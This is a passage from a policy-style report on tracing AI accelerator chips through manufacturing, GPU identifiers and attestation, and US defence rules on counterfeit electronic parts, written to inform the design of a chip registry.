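Wafer W7 appears in all four packages, and the four dies from it came from a single two-by-two block, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Only 5% of the packages (50 of 1,000) contain a die from W7, so the chance that four random packages would all contain one is about 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. The chance that any one of the 40 wafers would appear in all four is about 1 in 4,000, and the dies' positions make a coincidence even less likely.

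The engineer can now follow the links in the other direction to find the 46 other packages with a die from W7 and the servers that contain them. The company can then recall 50 packages instead of 1,000. This forward trace is also the one a registry would use.

*Debug And Traceability Of MCMs And Chiplets In The Manufacturing Test Process*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes Synopsys analysis software, shows how much a map can add. It describes a four-die module of which only 84% passed final test. Tracing the dies in the failed modules back to their wafers showed that 292 dies from one wafer, most of them from its centre, had gone into 73 modules that failed in the same way. These dies had all passed wafer test, but they had very low leakage current, which can go with slow performance. The test's lower limit for leakage was zero, so it could not reject them. The article covers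 just one wafer, and its writer warns against changing a test limit on that basis.

### Who sees which data

The last column of the genealogy table lists four different companies, and none of them necessarily has all the data in the table. T23 allows this. Shortly before SEMI published T23, Huntley wrote that a device's ID should not reveal what the device is, how many the supplier shipped or which lot they came from, since competitors or hackers could exploit that information. Many ECIDs contain a lot number, so a company that wants this much secrecy has to keep its ECID layout secret or use a different ID.

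Huntley describes how a fabless company would investigate the failure of a package with several dies. The company sends the package's ID to the assembly house, with which it already has a confidentiality agreement. The assembly house sends back its manufacturing data and the IDs of the dies inside. The company then takes those IDs to the foundries that made the dies. The foundries report directly to the company and not through the assembly house, which may know little about what the dies do. The company may not want the assembly house to learn more.

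| Company | What its records connect | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | A die, its wafer and its processing history | Which package the die went into |
| Memory maker | Memory dies and a stack | Which accelerator contains the stack |
| Assembly house | Dies, stacks and a package | What the dies do |
| Board assembler | A package and a board | Which wafers the dies came from |
| Fabless company | All of these, if its suppliers answer its requests | Where its customers' customers take the boards |

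An overseeing body could get the whole chain most quickly by asking the fabless company for the finished genealogy, but it would then have to trust that company not to leave anything out. It could instead collect records from each company and join them itself, which is more work but lets it check the companies' figures against each other. If the foundry reports 2,000 good compute dies and the assembly house reports 990 packages with two dies each, 20 dies should be in stock or in scrap. If the fabless company lists only 950 packages, somebody has to explain the other 40.

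The overseer would have to ask an assembly house how many packages it built under a particular customer's part number, because the assembly house may not know how many AI accelerators it has packaged. The fabless company would have to supply the list of part numbers, and a false list would hide whole products. The companies are also in several countries, so a single government might not be able to compel all of them to answer.

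### Adoption, especially in cars

Carmakers have the clearest reasons to pay for unit-level traceability. According to a 2019 Amkor article, they had paid about $40 billion a year in warranty claims over the previous five years, and a leading European carmaker estimated that semiconductor failures caused nearly 4% of its warranty costs. At that share, chip failures would cost the whole industry about $1.6 billion a year. Carmakers usually want a full failure report in under ten days, and US law requires them to report reliability problems to the road-safety regulator.

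A manager at Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that carmakers expect about ten defects per billion parts over a car's 16-year life. Yet the magazine reported in about 2020 that suppliers still did not normally share data with each other. Some carmakers had begun to join SEMI, and the magazine saw this as a possible sign that they would soon demand T23.

Amkor keeps unit-level data for at least 15 years for automotive customers and for five years for commercial ones. Under the commercial terms, an assembly house could delete an accelerator's data while the accelerator was still running in its second or third data centre. A registry would have to copy the data before it was deleted or require assembly houses to keep it longer.

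Evidence about other industries is mixed and comes largely from vendors. Inna Skvortsova of SEMI, in *Smart and Efficient Supply Chain Integration with SEMI Standards*, called E142 "broadly adopted" in 2019. But Siemens' *Single device tracking* (2026) claims that most manufacturers cannot track single devices without slowing production, and PDF Solutions describes lot-level tracking as a common practice that its product can replace. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a factory can use maps to tell its machines which dies to pick without permanently storing the links between dies and packages. Huntley, in *Single Device Traceability in Assembly without ECID*, expects single-device tracking to become mandatory even for fairly cheap consumer products. AI accelerators are better candidates for it than most of these products, because one bad die can ruin an expensive package.

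### Where the links break

Split lots often cause confusion. A factory might send ten wafers from a lot of 25 ahead for an urgent order, then merge the other 15 with a different lot. A database that tracks only lot numbers can later be used to narrow the search to several possible wafers, but not to identify the right one. Recording each wafer's ID avoids this. Stages may also use different ID formats. yieldWerx's *Semiconductor Traceability Using Lot Genealogy For Multi-Chip Modules* describes a customer that had to trace four devices through 17 stages with several formats, and whose manual method was slow and error-prone.

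Working quickly can reduce accuracy at the board factory. Ford (2017), in *Applying the New IPC Standard for Traceability Makes Compliance and Reporting Easier*, mentions workers who refill trays with no check that they used the right parts. Companies also agree on vague requirements, or leave data out of the contract to save money and later find that they needed it.

Other gaps are deliberate. SEMI presents its standards as a solution to a "previous unwillingness to share device information", which had prevented tracing from one end of the chain to the other. T23 makes sharing easier by giving companies an ID they can safely exchange, but it doesn't require them to share the data behind it.

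Repairs are probably the worst problem for a registry. Ford notes that some traceability records leave out parts that a repair station has replaced. In the example above, suppose a technician replaces package P-501 on board K-12 with P-777. If nobody updates the record, it will still list P-501 in server S-70, even if a repair shop has since restored and sold that package.

Calculating a board's identity from the IDs of all its components would make such a swap visible, because replacing any component would change the result. An executive at Mentor, a design-software company owned by Siemens, suggested this, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Uniquely Identifying PCBs, Subassemblies, And Packaging*. But a legitimate repair would also change the result, so the inspector would still need a repair record to tell the difference. IPC-1782 has a place for repair data, but it covers manufacturing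 and the supply chain, and doesn't require a data-centre technician who swaps a part years later to report the change.

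## Which identifiers does an AI accelerator carry, and who can read them?

An AI accelerator in a data centre has several identifiers. Some identify the processor, others the board underneath it, and others the server or a position inside it. A registry that mixed them up could count one chip twice, or lose track of it after a repair. This section mainly covers Nvidia because US export controls have centred on its chips and because it documents most of the numbers that software can read.

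Nvidia calls its accelerators graphics processing units (GPUs). A server needs Nvidia's driver to use them, and the driver comes with a command-line tool called nvidia-smi. An operator can use it to get the details of every GPU in the machine with one query. Other programs can get the same data from NVML, the software library behind the tool.

### The serial number on the board

A person can read the serial number with the power off. According to Nvidia (2023), every GPU it sells has a visible sticker with the number and a barcode, usually on the rear plate of a plug-in card. Nvidia's sample numbers have 13 digits, such as 1560220011008. A customs officer could scan the barcode on a loose card, but would have to open a finished server to scan a card inside it.

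Software can read the same number. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) describes it as a globally unique board serial number that matches the tag on the board. The function that returns it works on all products with an "inforom", a small memory that keeps the GPU's settings and history when the power is off. The serial is probably stored there, although Nvidia doesn't say so directly.

Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets administrators manage the machine remotely. Dell, HPE and Lenovo controllers can show GPU serial numbers on a web page. Some can also supply them through Redfish, a standard interface for server management, which lets a program collect a whole site's serials over the network. Nvidia cautions that some servers have no controller and some controllers cannot list the serials.

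These methods all need either physical access or a login, so the operator can read the serial at any time and an outsider needs the operator's permission.

Serial numbers are also a poor way to count GPUs. Nvidia warns in its nvidia-smi manual that several GPUs on one board might share a serial. If a company declared 1,000 boards with two GPUs each, a registry that counted serials could record 1,000 GPUs instead of 2,000. Nvidia's sample Redfish output also gives the same serial for a GPU and for the baseboard, the larger board that holds several GPUs. These values are probably placeholders, but a registry should still record what kind of part each serial belongs to.

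### The UUID and the PDI

The UUID (universally unique identifier) is a better choice for counting processors. Nvidia describes it as globally unique and immutable, and gives the example GPU-46a3bbe2-3e87-3dde-b464-a03eba0c21d7. Nvidia also notes that it doesn't match any label on the board, so an inspector has to power up the GPU to read it.

The nvidia-smi tool also reports a "Per Device Identifier", or PDI, a 64-bit number that Nvidia guarantees is unique to the GPU. Nvidia's open-source kernel driver generates the UUID from the PDI and a code for the chip design, so a registry that stored both the UUID and the PDI would gain little extra evidence. The PDI is probably in permanent memory on the processor itself. If so, both numbers stay with the processor when a repair shop moves it to another board.

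Counting UUIDs can overstate or understate the number of GPUs in a server. An operator can split one GPU into several smaller virtual ones, which Nvidia calls MIG devices, and each gets its own globally unique UUID. A server with eight GPUs, each split into seven, would have 56 UUIDs for virtual devices in addition to the eight for the real ones, and a registry would have to accept only those eight. A count can also miss GPUs, because administrators can tell the driver to exclude them. The tool has a separate command for listing excluded GPUs, so an inspector should run it as well as the standard listing command.

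### Part numbers and temporary numbers

A part number identifies a model or version of a product. Every unit of that version has the same one, so part numbers can't be used to tell units apart. Nvidia lists separate part numbers for the board, the GPU and the field-replaceable unit (FRU), which is a part that a technician can swap on site. The GPU board in the Redfish sample has the part number 900-21228-3850-100. A registry would need part numbers to work out how much computing power each entry represents.

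Some other fields look more permanent than they are. The driver assigns the "Board ID", mainly to show which GPUs are on the same board. The bus ID gives a GPU's position in the server's internal wiring, and Nvidia notes that such details may change when someone adds, removes or moves cards. On the newest GPUs, an administrator can also set a hostname of up to 63 characters, but the GPU loses it at the next reset.

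### The server around the GPU

In some systems, nvidia-smi can report the serial number of the chassis that contains the GPU, as well as the GPU's slot and tray. This is useful for a registry because the link between GPU and server is otherwise in the server builder's records, which may be out of date.

Not every machine provides every identifier, however. Nvidia describes these fields as platform-specific, and the tool prints "N/A" for any that a machine doesn't support. In the Redfish sample, the chassis serial number is blank.

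| Identifier | Where it is | Who assigns it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die ID | Permanent memory on the die | Whoever runs wafer test, to the designer's format | Nvidia and its suppliers; possibly others through the test port |
| PDI and UUID | Probably derived from permanent memory on the processor | Nvidia | Anyone who can run Nvidia's software on the server |
| Board serial | Sticker, and probably the inforom | Nvidia or its board maker | Anyone who can see the sticker or log in to the server or its controller |
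| Part numbers | Board and GPU data | Nvidia | Anyone who can log in |
| Device certificate | Nvidia's certificate service, for a secret key inside the GPU | Nvidia | Anyone who can run an attestation |
| Chassis serial | Platform data in some servers | Probably the chassis maker | Anyone who can log in |

### The device certificate

A device certificate gives better evidence than the numbers a server's software reports, because Nvidia issues it for a secret key inside the chip. In attestation, a verifier sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU signs a report containing it. A correct signature proves that a chip with a certified key has just answered. In a document about its switch systems, Nvidia says that only the device holding such a key can access it. A public Nvidia web service provides the certificates.

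It is harder to tell which chip produced an attestation result. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result, including the hardware model and a "Universal Entity Id", or ueid. Version 1.0 also lists the GPU's UUID, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 do not, and none of the three lists the board serial. Nvidia's list does not explain how the ueid relates to the UUID or to the number on the sticker.

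If an inspector asks eight GPUs to attest and gets eight valid results with different ueids, the inspector has good evidence that eight genuine GPUs responded. The results alone do not show that these are the eight boards on the operator's declaration, which lists them by serial number. The inspector could read the serials and ueids in the same session, but would then have to trust the server's software to pair them correctly. A list from Nvidia matching each ueid to a serial would remove that dependence.

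A genuine chip can also fail attestation. When a customer prepares to return a faulty GPU, Nvidia's diagnostic software may permanently switch off bad memory channels by programming fuses. Nvidia says in an advisory that this changes the physical measurements that attestation checks. Drivers older than version r550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so a repaired Hopper-generation GPU, such as the H100, can fail without any tampering.

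### The die ID

Nvidia lists a serial number, UUID and PDI in nvidia-smi, but no separate field for a die ID. The PDI might contain the die's lot, wafer and position on the wafer, or it might be an unrelated number that Nvidia uses to look up those details in a database. An outsider cannot tell which from Nvidia's description.

nacicankaya expects that an inspector could read the die ID of an AI chip through its test port without opening the package. Because the ECID instruction is optional, this still needs confirmation for each product.

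The number of IDs per accelerator is also uncertain. Nvidia's Blackwell processors combine two compute dies that software treats as a single GPU. If the factory gave each die its own ID, as seems likely, one UUID corresponds to two die IDs. A registry that compared the foundry's count of dies with an operator's count of GPUs would need to know how many dies each GPU model contains.

### Which numbers are tied together

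Nvidia says that the serial number reported in software matches the one on the sticker. The same query returns the serial number and the UUID, so an operator could list both for a whole data centre without Nvidia's help. The list could also include the chassis serial number where the server supports it.

Nvidia would have to supply the link from a UUID back to a particular wafer, using its genealogy records for the package. It may well already have a table linking the two, but this is an inference from how the industry works. The link from a serial number to its first buyer is also in Nvidia's sales records.

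An inspector who records serials and UUIDs together can learn something from how they change. Imagine a reading in March and another in September:

| What the inspector finds in September | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same serial and UUID, different chassis | Someone moved the whole board to another server |
| Same serial, different UUID | A repair shop replaced the processor, or someone copied the serial |
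| Different serial, same UUID | A repair shop put the processor on another board, or someone changed the serial |
| Different serial and UUID, same chassis and slot | A technician exchanged the whole board |

These explanations assume that the UUID stays with the processor and the serial with the board. Nvidia's definitions suggest this but do not mention repairs. In the last case, a registry would also have to find out what happened to the old board. Nvidia should have a record of its return if it went back under warranty, but there may be no such record if the operator sold it.

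### Warranty and returns

The best-documented use of serial numbers is customer service. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* explains that the company collects a GPU's serial number to track the physical item for warranty, returns and inventory. Nvidia uses the UUID to connect health measurements from the same GPU over time.

Nvidia could learn of some diversion through returns. If a company in one country returns a faulty board that Nvidia sold to a server builder for a customer in another, Nvidia could notice the mismatch by comparing the return with its sales records. But it may not routinely make this comparison, and a smuggler's customer may prefer to pay for a private repair.

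GPUs also store data that could help a buyer judge whether a board is new. The inforom records total running time, so a buyer could question a supposedly unused accelerator with a year of running time. Some memory error counts last for the life of the GPU, and on recent generations nvidia-smi cannot clear them.

### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing Nvidia has to a running inventory of chips in use. It began as an opt-in product for monitoring temperature, power and faults across many servers, but Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to use it. It is free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants. The customer installs a small program called an agent on each server, and the agent sends data to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

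For each GPU, the agent collects the model, UUID, serial number and bus ID. It also collects the machine's UUID, hostname, and public and private IP addresses. Nvidia's list of machine data does not include a PDI, die ID or chassis serial number. Without a chassis serial number, the link between a GPU and its server depends on the machine's UUID, which may belong to a virtual machine rather than a physical one.

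Cloud tenants can also enrol GPUs they rent, so an inventory entry may identify a GPU's user rather than its owner. If another tenant later enrols the same GPU, a registry would have to recognise the repeated UUID and avoid treating the change as a sale.

Customers supply the "compute zone" names that Nvidia's software displays for their GPUs. Nvidia's *Inventory* instructs them to have the agent send the zone's name, and the service displays "Unassigned" if they leave it out. An operator could therefore move a server from Oslo to another country and keep the label "Oslo". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded from the zone view that the software can detect physical location, but a zone label alone doesn't establish where a GPU is. The public internet address provides a separate clue, though an operator could route the traffic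 through Norway. Nvidia may use stronger checks for the cloud providers that it requires to take part.

Fleet Intelligence can also run attestation on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, daily or on demand, and report whether each GPU passed. It supports Hopper GPUs without attestation, so for an H100 or H200 it relies on the numbers that the server's software reports. According to nacicankaya, US authorities shut down a smuggling network in December 2025 that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China.

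Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, and it cannot switch off a smuggled GPU. Tom's Hardware inferred that Nvidia could probably use the data to work out how a GPU had reached China, which is reasonable up to a point. Nvidia could match the serial to its first buyer and then ask that buyer about the next sale. But the GPU would appear in the data only if somebody had installed the agent and connected the server to Nvidia's service. If an enrolled GPU later stops reporting, the operator may have switched it off, removed the agent, sent the board for repair or sold it.

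### AMD, Google and Huawei

AMD also identifies the processor and the product separately. Its open-source Linux driver provides a unique ID for the GPU, which stays the same when the card moves to another machine. On certain server cards, the driver also provides a product serial number. A registry could store the two together, as it would Nvidia's UUID and board serial. Huawei's npu-smi, its equivalent of nvidia-smi, can report a serial number for Ascend boards.

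Google designs its TPU accelerators for its own data centres and mostly rents them out as a cloud service. A typical customer works with a virtual machine and never handles the board, so outsiders have fewer opportunities to read a hardware serial. However, Google also owns and operates the TPUs in its own buildings, so it could connect its production records for those chips to a location without asking a chain of resellers.

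## What do US defence rules require of buyers of electronic parts?

US defence contractors must by law know where their electronic parts came from, whereas chip companies create most of the identifiers and records described so far for their own purposes and can largely keep them private. Contractors must buy from the manufacturer or an approved kind of seller where they can, track parts until the government accepts the finished product, and test parts whose history they cannot document. Congress ordered these rules in December 2011, after a Senate inquiry found used and relabelled chips in military aircraft and missile systems.

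### The Senate inquiry

The Senate Armed Services Committee opened its investigation in March 2011. Its staff asked several large defence contractors and some of their test laboratories to list the suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases covering more than a million parts. The staff traced the parts in about 100 of these cases back from buyer to seller.

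*The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a hearing in November 2011, describes one of these trails, for transistors in the night-vision and targeting system of a Navy helicopter, the SH-60B. Huajie Electronics of Shenzhen, China, sold them to a British distributor, which sold them to a company in California, which sold them to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson sent them to a recycler as scrap, with 72 pounds of surplus stock. The recycler, which also sold parts, sold the transistors as new to a Texas firm that made filters for Raytheon, and reported that the packaging had looked original. Raytheon built the filters into the targeting system.

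More than 70% of the traced cases led back to China, according to a summary that the Senate Armed Services Committee issued with its final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). The next largest sources were Britain and Canada, where the committee found companies reselling Chinese parts. More than 650 companies had supplied the parts in the 1,800 cases. These figures cover only the fakes that contractors had noticed, so they don't give a rate of counterfeiting.

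The inquiry also found problems with how contractors tested parts and reported fakes. A supplier in Shenzhen chose 18 memory chips as a test sample for a distributor that served L-3 Communications, a large contractor. The sample passed, and the supplier then sold more than 10,000 of the chips, which turned out to be counterfeit. L-3 found the problem in November 2010 but did not tell the Air Force that its C-27J transport aircraft were affected until September 2011. On a Boeing P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft, a part fell out of its socket in the ice detector. The detector's maker warned Boeing in January 2010 that the parts were used but made to look new. Boeing told the Navy more than a year and a half later, after the committee asked about the parts.

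Replacing suspect memory chips in the computers of one missile system cost nearly $2.7 million, and the government paid. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, wanted contractors to pay such costs in future, whatever their type of contract.

### GAO's undercover purchases

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to try buying military-grade parts online. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how investigators set up a fictitious company with a website and invented employees, then applied to join three internet platforms where vendors sell hard-to-find parts. Two accepted the company, and none of the three contacted its references.

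GAO then made 16 purchases:

| What GAO ordered | Purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real part numbers for obsolete or rare parts | 7 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Real part numbers, with a date code later than the end of production | 5 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Invented part numbers | 4 | Vendors supplied parts that do not exist |

An independent laboratory examined the 12 purchases with real part numbers. In one case, a solvent took off the package's surface and revealed traces of a different manufacturer's name and part number. In another, the laboratory opened two packages and found dies from a competitor of the company named on the outside. Such a laboratory uses no stronger term than "suspect counterfeit".

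All 16 purchases came from China, as did 334 of the 396 vendors that responded to GAO's requests. GAO warned against using its sample to estimate how many parts are fake, because it had deliberately looked for rare parts and chosen from the lowest-priced vendors. But a repair shop with an old radar and a limited budget might well shop the same way. Military equipment often stays in service for decades, long after the chipmaker has stopped producing its parts.

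### Section 818

Levin and the committee's senior Republican, John McCain, based an amendment to the annual defence act on the preliminary findings. A revised version became section 818 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2012. It required the Defense Department to define counterfeit parts, make contractors responsible for detecting them, and steer purchases towards manufacturers and their authorised dealers. Contractors also had to report suspected counterfeits within 60 days.

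The section also addressed Levin's complaint about costs by barring contractors from charging the government for counterfeit parts or for the work of replacing them. A year later, Congress added a narrow exception. A contractor could recover the money only if it had an approved detection system, had received the parts from the government, and had reported the problem in time. Congress has since widened the second condition to include parts that the contractor bought in accordance with the sourcing rules, which gives contractors a financial reason to follow the rules.

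The Defense Department implemented section 818 mainly through two contract clauses in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the general federal purchasing rules. Clause 252.246-7008 covers where contractors may buy parts and how they track them, and clause 252.246-7007 requires some contractors to run a wider system for detecting counterfeit parts.

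### Where a contractor may buy

*Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), the current text of clause 7008, sets out three tiers of sources and requires the contractor to start with the top tier.

| Tier | When it applies | Permitted sellers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The part is in production or in stock at one of these sellers | The original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, and sellers that get the part only from them | No special notice or testing |
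| 2 | The part is out of production, and no tier 1 seller has it in stock | Sellers that the contractor itself has identified as trustworthy | The contractor checks sellers against industry standards, answers for the parts' authenticity, and accepts government review of its choices |
| 3 | Neither tier can supply the part | Anyone else | The contractor promptly tells the contracting officer in writing, tests the part and keeps the results |

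The tier 3 conditions also apply when a subcontractor refuses to accept the clause, or when the contractor cannot confirm that a part is new and that the supplier has not mixed it with used or returned stock. The second situation can arise with any seller, even one the contractor has approved.

An "electronic part" can be a chip, a simple component such as a resistor, or a whole circuit assembly. An AI accelerator would therefore count as one whether it is a packaged chip or a complete board. A defence contractor building a server could buy the board from Nvidia or an authorised distributor under tier 1. If either had it in stock, the contractor could not buy from a broker to save money.

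Under the clause, the "original component manufacturer" is the organisation that designs a part and owns its intellectual property. For an Nvidia accelerator, that is Nvidia, although TSMC makes the wafers. The top tier therefore does not protect against surplus chips that a foundry made without permission, if they somehow entered the designer's own stock.

### Tracking a part, or testing it

Clause 7008 also requires contractors to have processes for tracking parts from the original manufacturer to the government's acceptance of the product, whether the parts arrive loose or inside an assembly. Original manufacturers and authorised suppliers are exempt. Everyone else must pass the clause on to their subcontractors, unless the subcontractor is the original manufacturer.

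A contractor that cannot trace a part back to its manufacturer may still use it, but must inspect, test and authenticate it first. The contractor must keep either the tracking record or the test record and show it to the government on request. Federal rules on contract records generally require keeping it for three years after the final payment.

Accepting a test in place of a record makes sense for a buyer worried about fakes, because a genuine, unused chip should work even if its papers are missing. A registry could not accept tests in place of records, because laboratory tests cannot detect diversion.

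### The twelve-part detection system

*Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), the current text of clause 7007, applies directly to contractors that are subject to the Cost Accounting Standards. These are federal rules on how larger government contractors calculate and report their costs. Such a contractor must have a system with policies covering at least twelve areas:

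1. Staff training.
2. Inspection and testing, with criteria for accepting or rejecting parts.
3. Processes to stop counterfeits from spreading.
4. Tracking of parts from the original manufacturer to government acceptance.
5. Use of suppliers as clause 7008 requires.
6. Reporting and quarantine of counterfeit and suspect parts.
7. Methods for identifying suspect parts and quickly deciding whether they are fake.
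8. Design, operation and maintenance of the detection system.
9. Passing the requirements down to subcontractors.
10. Keeping up with new counterfeiting methods.
11. Checking reports from GIDEP, the programme for sharing warnings about suspect parts, and from other credible sources.
12. Control of obsolete parts.

The sixth area includes a ban on returning suspect parts to the seller until someone has confirmed they are authentic. Returning fakes for a refund would put them back on the market, where another contractor might buy them.

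A contractor without an acceptable anti-counterfeiting system can lose approval of its purchasing system or have payments withheld, and it has to absorb the cost of any fakes. Government reviewers examine the anti-counterfeiting system as part of a wider review of the contractor's purchasing.

Clause 7007's requirements also apply to subcontractors that are not under the accounting standards. A covered contractor must include the clause's requirements in its subcontracts for electronic parts, but must leave out the opening sentence, which limits them to firms under those standards. A small company that sells circuit boards to a covered contractor must therefore meet the requirements in the twelve areas too.

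This clause's definition of a counterfeit includes "false identification of grade, serial number, lot number, date code, or performance characteristics". A genuine accelerator sold to a defence contractor under another board's serial number would probably count as counterfeit, but one that had been smuggled and sold under its own serial number would not.

### An obsolete chip from a broker

Both clauses would apply, for example, to a contractor that repairs radars from 2004 and needs 40 memory chips of a model discontinued in 2011.

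The contractor first asks the manufacturer, its authorised distributors and any company with permission to keep making the old design. None has the chip, so the contractor moves to tier 2 and finds a broker it has already approved. The broker has 45 chips with a 2010 date code and an invoice from an earlier distributor, but no document connecting that distributor to the manufacturer. The broker also cannot confirm that nobody mixed returned parts into the stock.

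The contractor may buy the chips, but it must test them because of the gap in the record and notify the contracting officer because of the doubt about returned stock. A single notice can cover the whole group of radars if it identifies the assemblies that contain the chips, for instance by serial number.

Clause 7007 requires the contractor to choose tests based on the chance of receiving a fake, the chance that the test would detect it, and the harm if someone installed it. Suppose the contractor estimates a 20% chance that a given lot is fake, and that checking the markings would detect 70% of fake lots. The chance of receiving a fake lot and missing it would then be 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. Adding X-rays and opening five of the packages would raise detection to 95% and lower that chance to 1%. Checking the markings might be enough for a display light. For a radar, the contractor would presumably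 pay for the extra tests and accept the loss of five chips.

If the chips pass, the contractor installs the remaining 40. Its files then contain the broker's invoice, the test report, the notice and the list of radars. If the X-rays show two sizes of die, the contractor quarantines the lot, reports it to the contracting officer and GIDEP, and looks for other chips.

Nobody in this example has to record an individual identity for any of the 40 chips. If a warning about the lot appears later, the contractor can find the radars that contain chips from it, which is all a repair manager needs. But an overseer could not find out whether a particular chip was in a particular radar. The broker may also have sold other chips from the lot to other contractors, each of which would have its own file.

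### The rules in 2026

The two clauses remain in use after a large reduction in US purchasing rules. In 2025 a presidential order called for the removal of any federal purchasing rule that was neither required by statute nor essential to sound procurement. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, made the resulting changes to its quality rules in the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026). A class deviation instructs contracting officers to use new text in place of the published regulation. This one took effect on 1 February 2026 and lasts until the department rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. It keeps the three tiers, the twelve areas and the instruction to put both clauses into contracts.

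The two clauses cover different contracts. Contracting officers must use clause 7008 when they buy electronic parts or products containing them, including ordinary commercial products. They do not use clause 7007 in contracts reserved for small businesses. The accounting standards also do not apply to purchases of commercial products, so a company that sells the Pentagon only standard commercial AI servers would normally have to follow clause 7008 but not run the twelve-part system.

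Changes to the Cost Accounting Standards are likely to have more effect on clause 7007 than the class deviation. Contractors with "full" coverage must follow all the standards, while those with "modified" coverage follow fewer. Redstone GCI's *DoD Class Deviation Raises Full CAS and Disclosure Thresholds to $100 Million* (2026), an article by a consultancy for government contractors, reports that in July 2026 the department raised the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million. That change alone takes nobody out of clause 7007, because contractors between the two figures move from full to modified coverage, and the department said in 2014 that the clause applies to both.

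A contract of $7.5 million used to be enough to trigger modified coverage under the accounting standards. The defence act for fiscal 2026 removed that trigger and set a threshold of $35 million. A company whose largest defence contract is worth $20 million could therefore fall outside the accounting standards, and so outside clause 7007. It would still have to follow clause 7008, and to meet the twelve requirements whenever it worked as a subcontractor to a covered company.

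It is less clear when this will happen. Redstone GCI argues that the $35 million figure already applies because it is in the statute, and the department's auditors used it in an alert in August 2026. The department's July instruction did not mention it, apparently because officials were waiting for the board that writes the accounting standards to act on the new thresholds it had proposed. Clause 7007 refers to the statute "as implemented" in the board's regulations, which somewhat supports the department's more cautious reading. On either reading, fewer firms will probably have a direct duty to run a detection system.

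### A ban that depends on the factory

A separate law will soon require some knowledge of where a chip was made. Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 bars all federal agencies, not only the Defense Department, from buying products or services that contain chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or their affiliates. The ban takes effect in December 2027 and does not require agencies to remove equipment they already have.

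Neither DFARS clause would reliably identify such chips. SMIC makes chips that other companies design, and a tracking record under clause 7008 can begin with the designer. A contractor might therefore have a complete record of a chip's path from the designer and still not know which foundry made the die. The genealogy records of the designer and its assembly house would identify the foundry.

Congress did not require contractors to collect those records. Under section 5949, contractors can reasonably rely on their suppliers' certifications and do not have to pay for independent audits. A certification that a server contains no SMIC chips could be true and useful without identifying any individual chip. The ban is most relevant to a registry because it makes the factory that produced a chip a legal concern for the buyer, which gives large customers a reason to ask for better records.

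### What contractors do not have to record

The tracking duty in both clauses is "risk-based", so a contractor can keep detailed records for a flight computer and simpler ones for a cheap part whose failure would do little harm. Neither clause requires the contractor to read a chip's ECID, record a serial number for each part, or link a package to the wafer its chip came from. Purchase records with a part number, quantity and lot code can be enough.

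Contractors keep these records themselves. The government can ask for them, but the clauses do not create a central collection, so officials have to know which contractor to ask. Suppose three contractors each bought chips from the same broker. If one reports a fake, the other two may find out through GIDEP, but no official has a list of all three purchases, and no government list includes the broker's unsold stock.

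The tracking duty ends when the government accepts the product. If an air base later moves a circuit board from one aircraft to another, or sells it as surplus, clause 7008 does not require the contractor to update its file. The Defense Department has separate rules for marking and registering some of its property. An AI chip registry would need most of its information from the period after acceptance.

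The clauses also work only because a contractor that ignores them risks its government payments and purchasing approval. Many buyers of AI accelerators are private companies with no defence contracts, so they have no duty under either clause.

### Why the department left so much open

The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2014), the final rule that created clause 7007, explains why the department allowed this flexibility and responds to 50 sets of public comments. Many commenters wanted a unique identifier on every electronic part. One proposed serial codes that a buyer could authenticate digitally, and another wanted the department to choose a technology that would produce measurable data.

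The department agreed that unique identifiers had benefits, but it decided to specify the outcome and let contractors choose the method. It also chose not to require a particular industry standard, because the standards on counterfeits differed from one another and were still changing, so a rule that named one could soon be out of date. The 2014 text mentioned item identifiers as an optional way of tracking parts, but the current clause no longer does.

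Cost was another reason. The department agreed that testing every part would be too expensive, and argued that the risk is much lower for parts from authorised sources with good records. This argument is hard to dispute for resistors that cost a few cents, but it is weaker for accelerators, which are expensive, few compared with ordinary components, and already have serial numbers.

Some critics objected that a contractor could take every reasonable precaution and still have to pay for a fake. Others warned that important suppliers might leave the defence market rather than accept the risk. The department replied that the contractor's duty was to run a risk-based system, but the statute left it little room to relax the rule on costs. Clause 7008 later addressed part of the concern about suppliers by letting contractors buy from a supplier that refuses the clause, provided the contractors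 test the parts and notify the government.

Other critics said that the rule was aimed at the wrong companies. Large contractors were subject to the accounting standards, but counterfeits tended to enter through small suppliers several steps below them. The department responded by extending the requirements to subcontractors at every level, but each company has to enforce them on the next. The scrap dealer in the Senate's helicopter case probably had no idea that the transistors would end up in a defence product.

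Several commenters also doubted that the government had enough staff to check the new systems. The department answered that its reviewers do as many purchasing reviews as they can each year, and rank contractors by risk because demand can exceed capacity. So a contractor's records could go unexamined for some time. A registry that relied on company files would have the same problem unless somebody paid for enough inspectors.

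### The DNA marks

One part of the Defense Department did try to impose a particular technology. In late 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies most of the military's spare parts, began to require suppliers of certain microchips to mark them with DNA. A Senate Armed Services Committee inquiry had found that the agency neither reported counterfeits consistently nor kept a list of those it had received.

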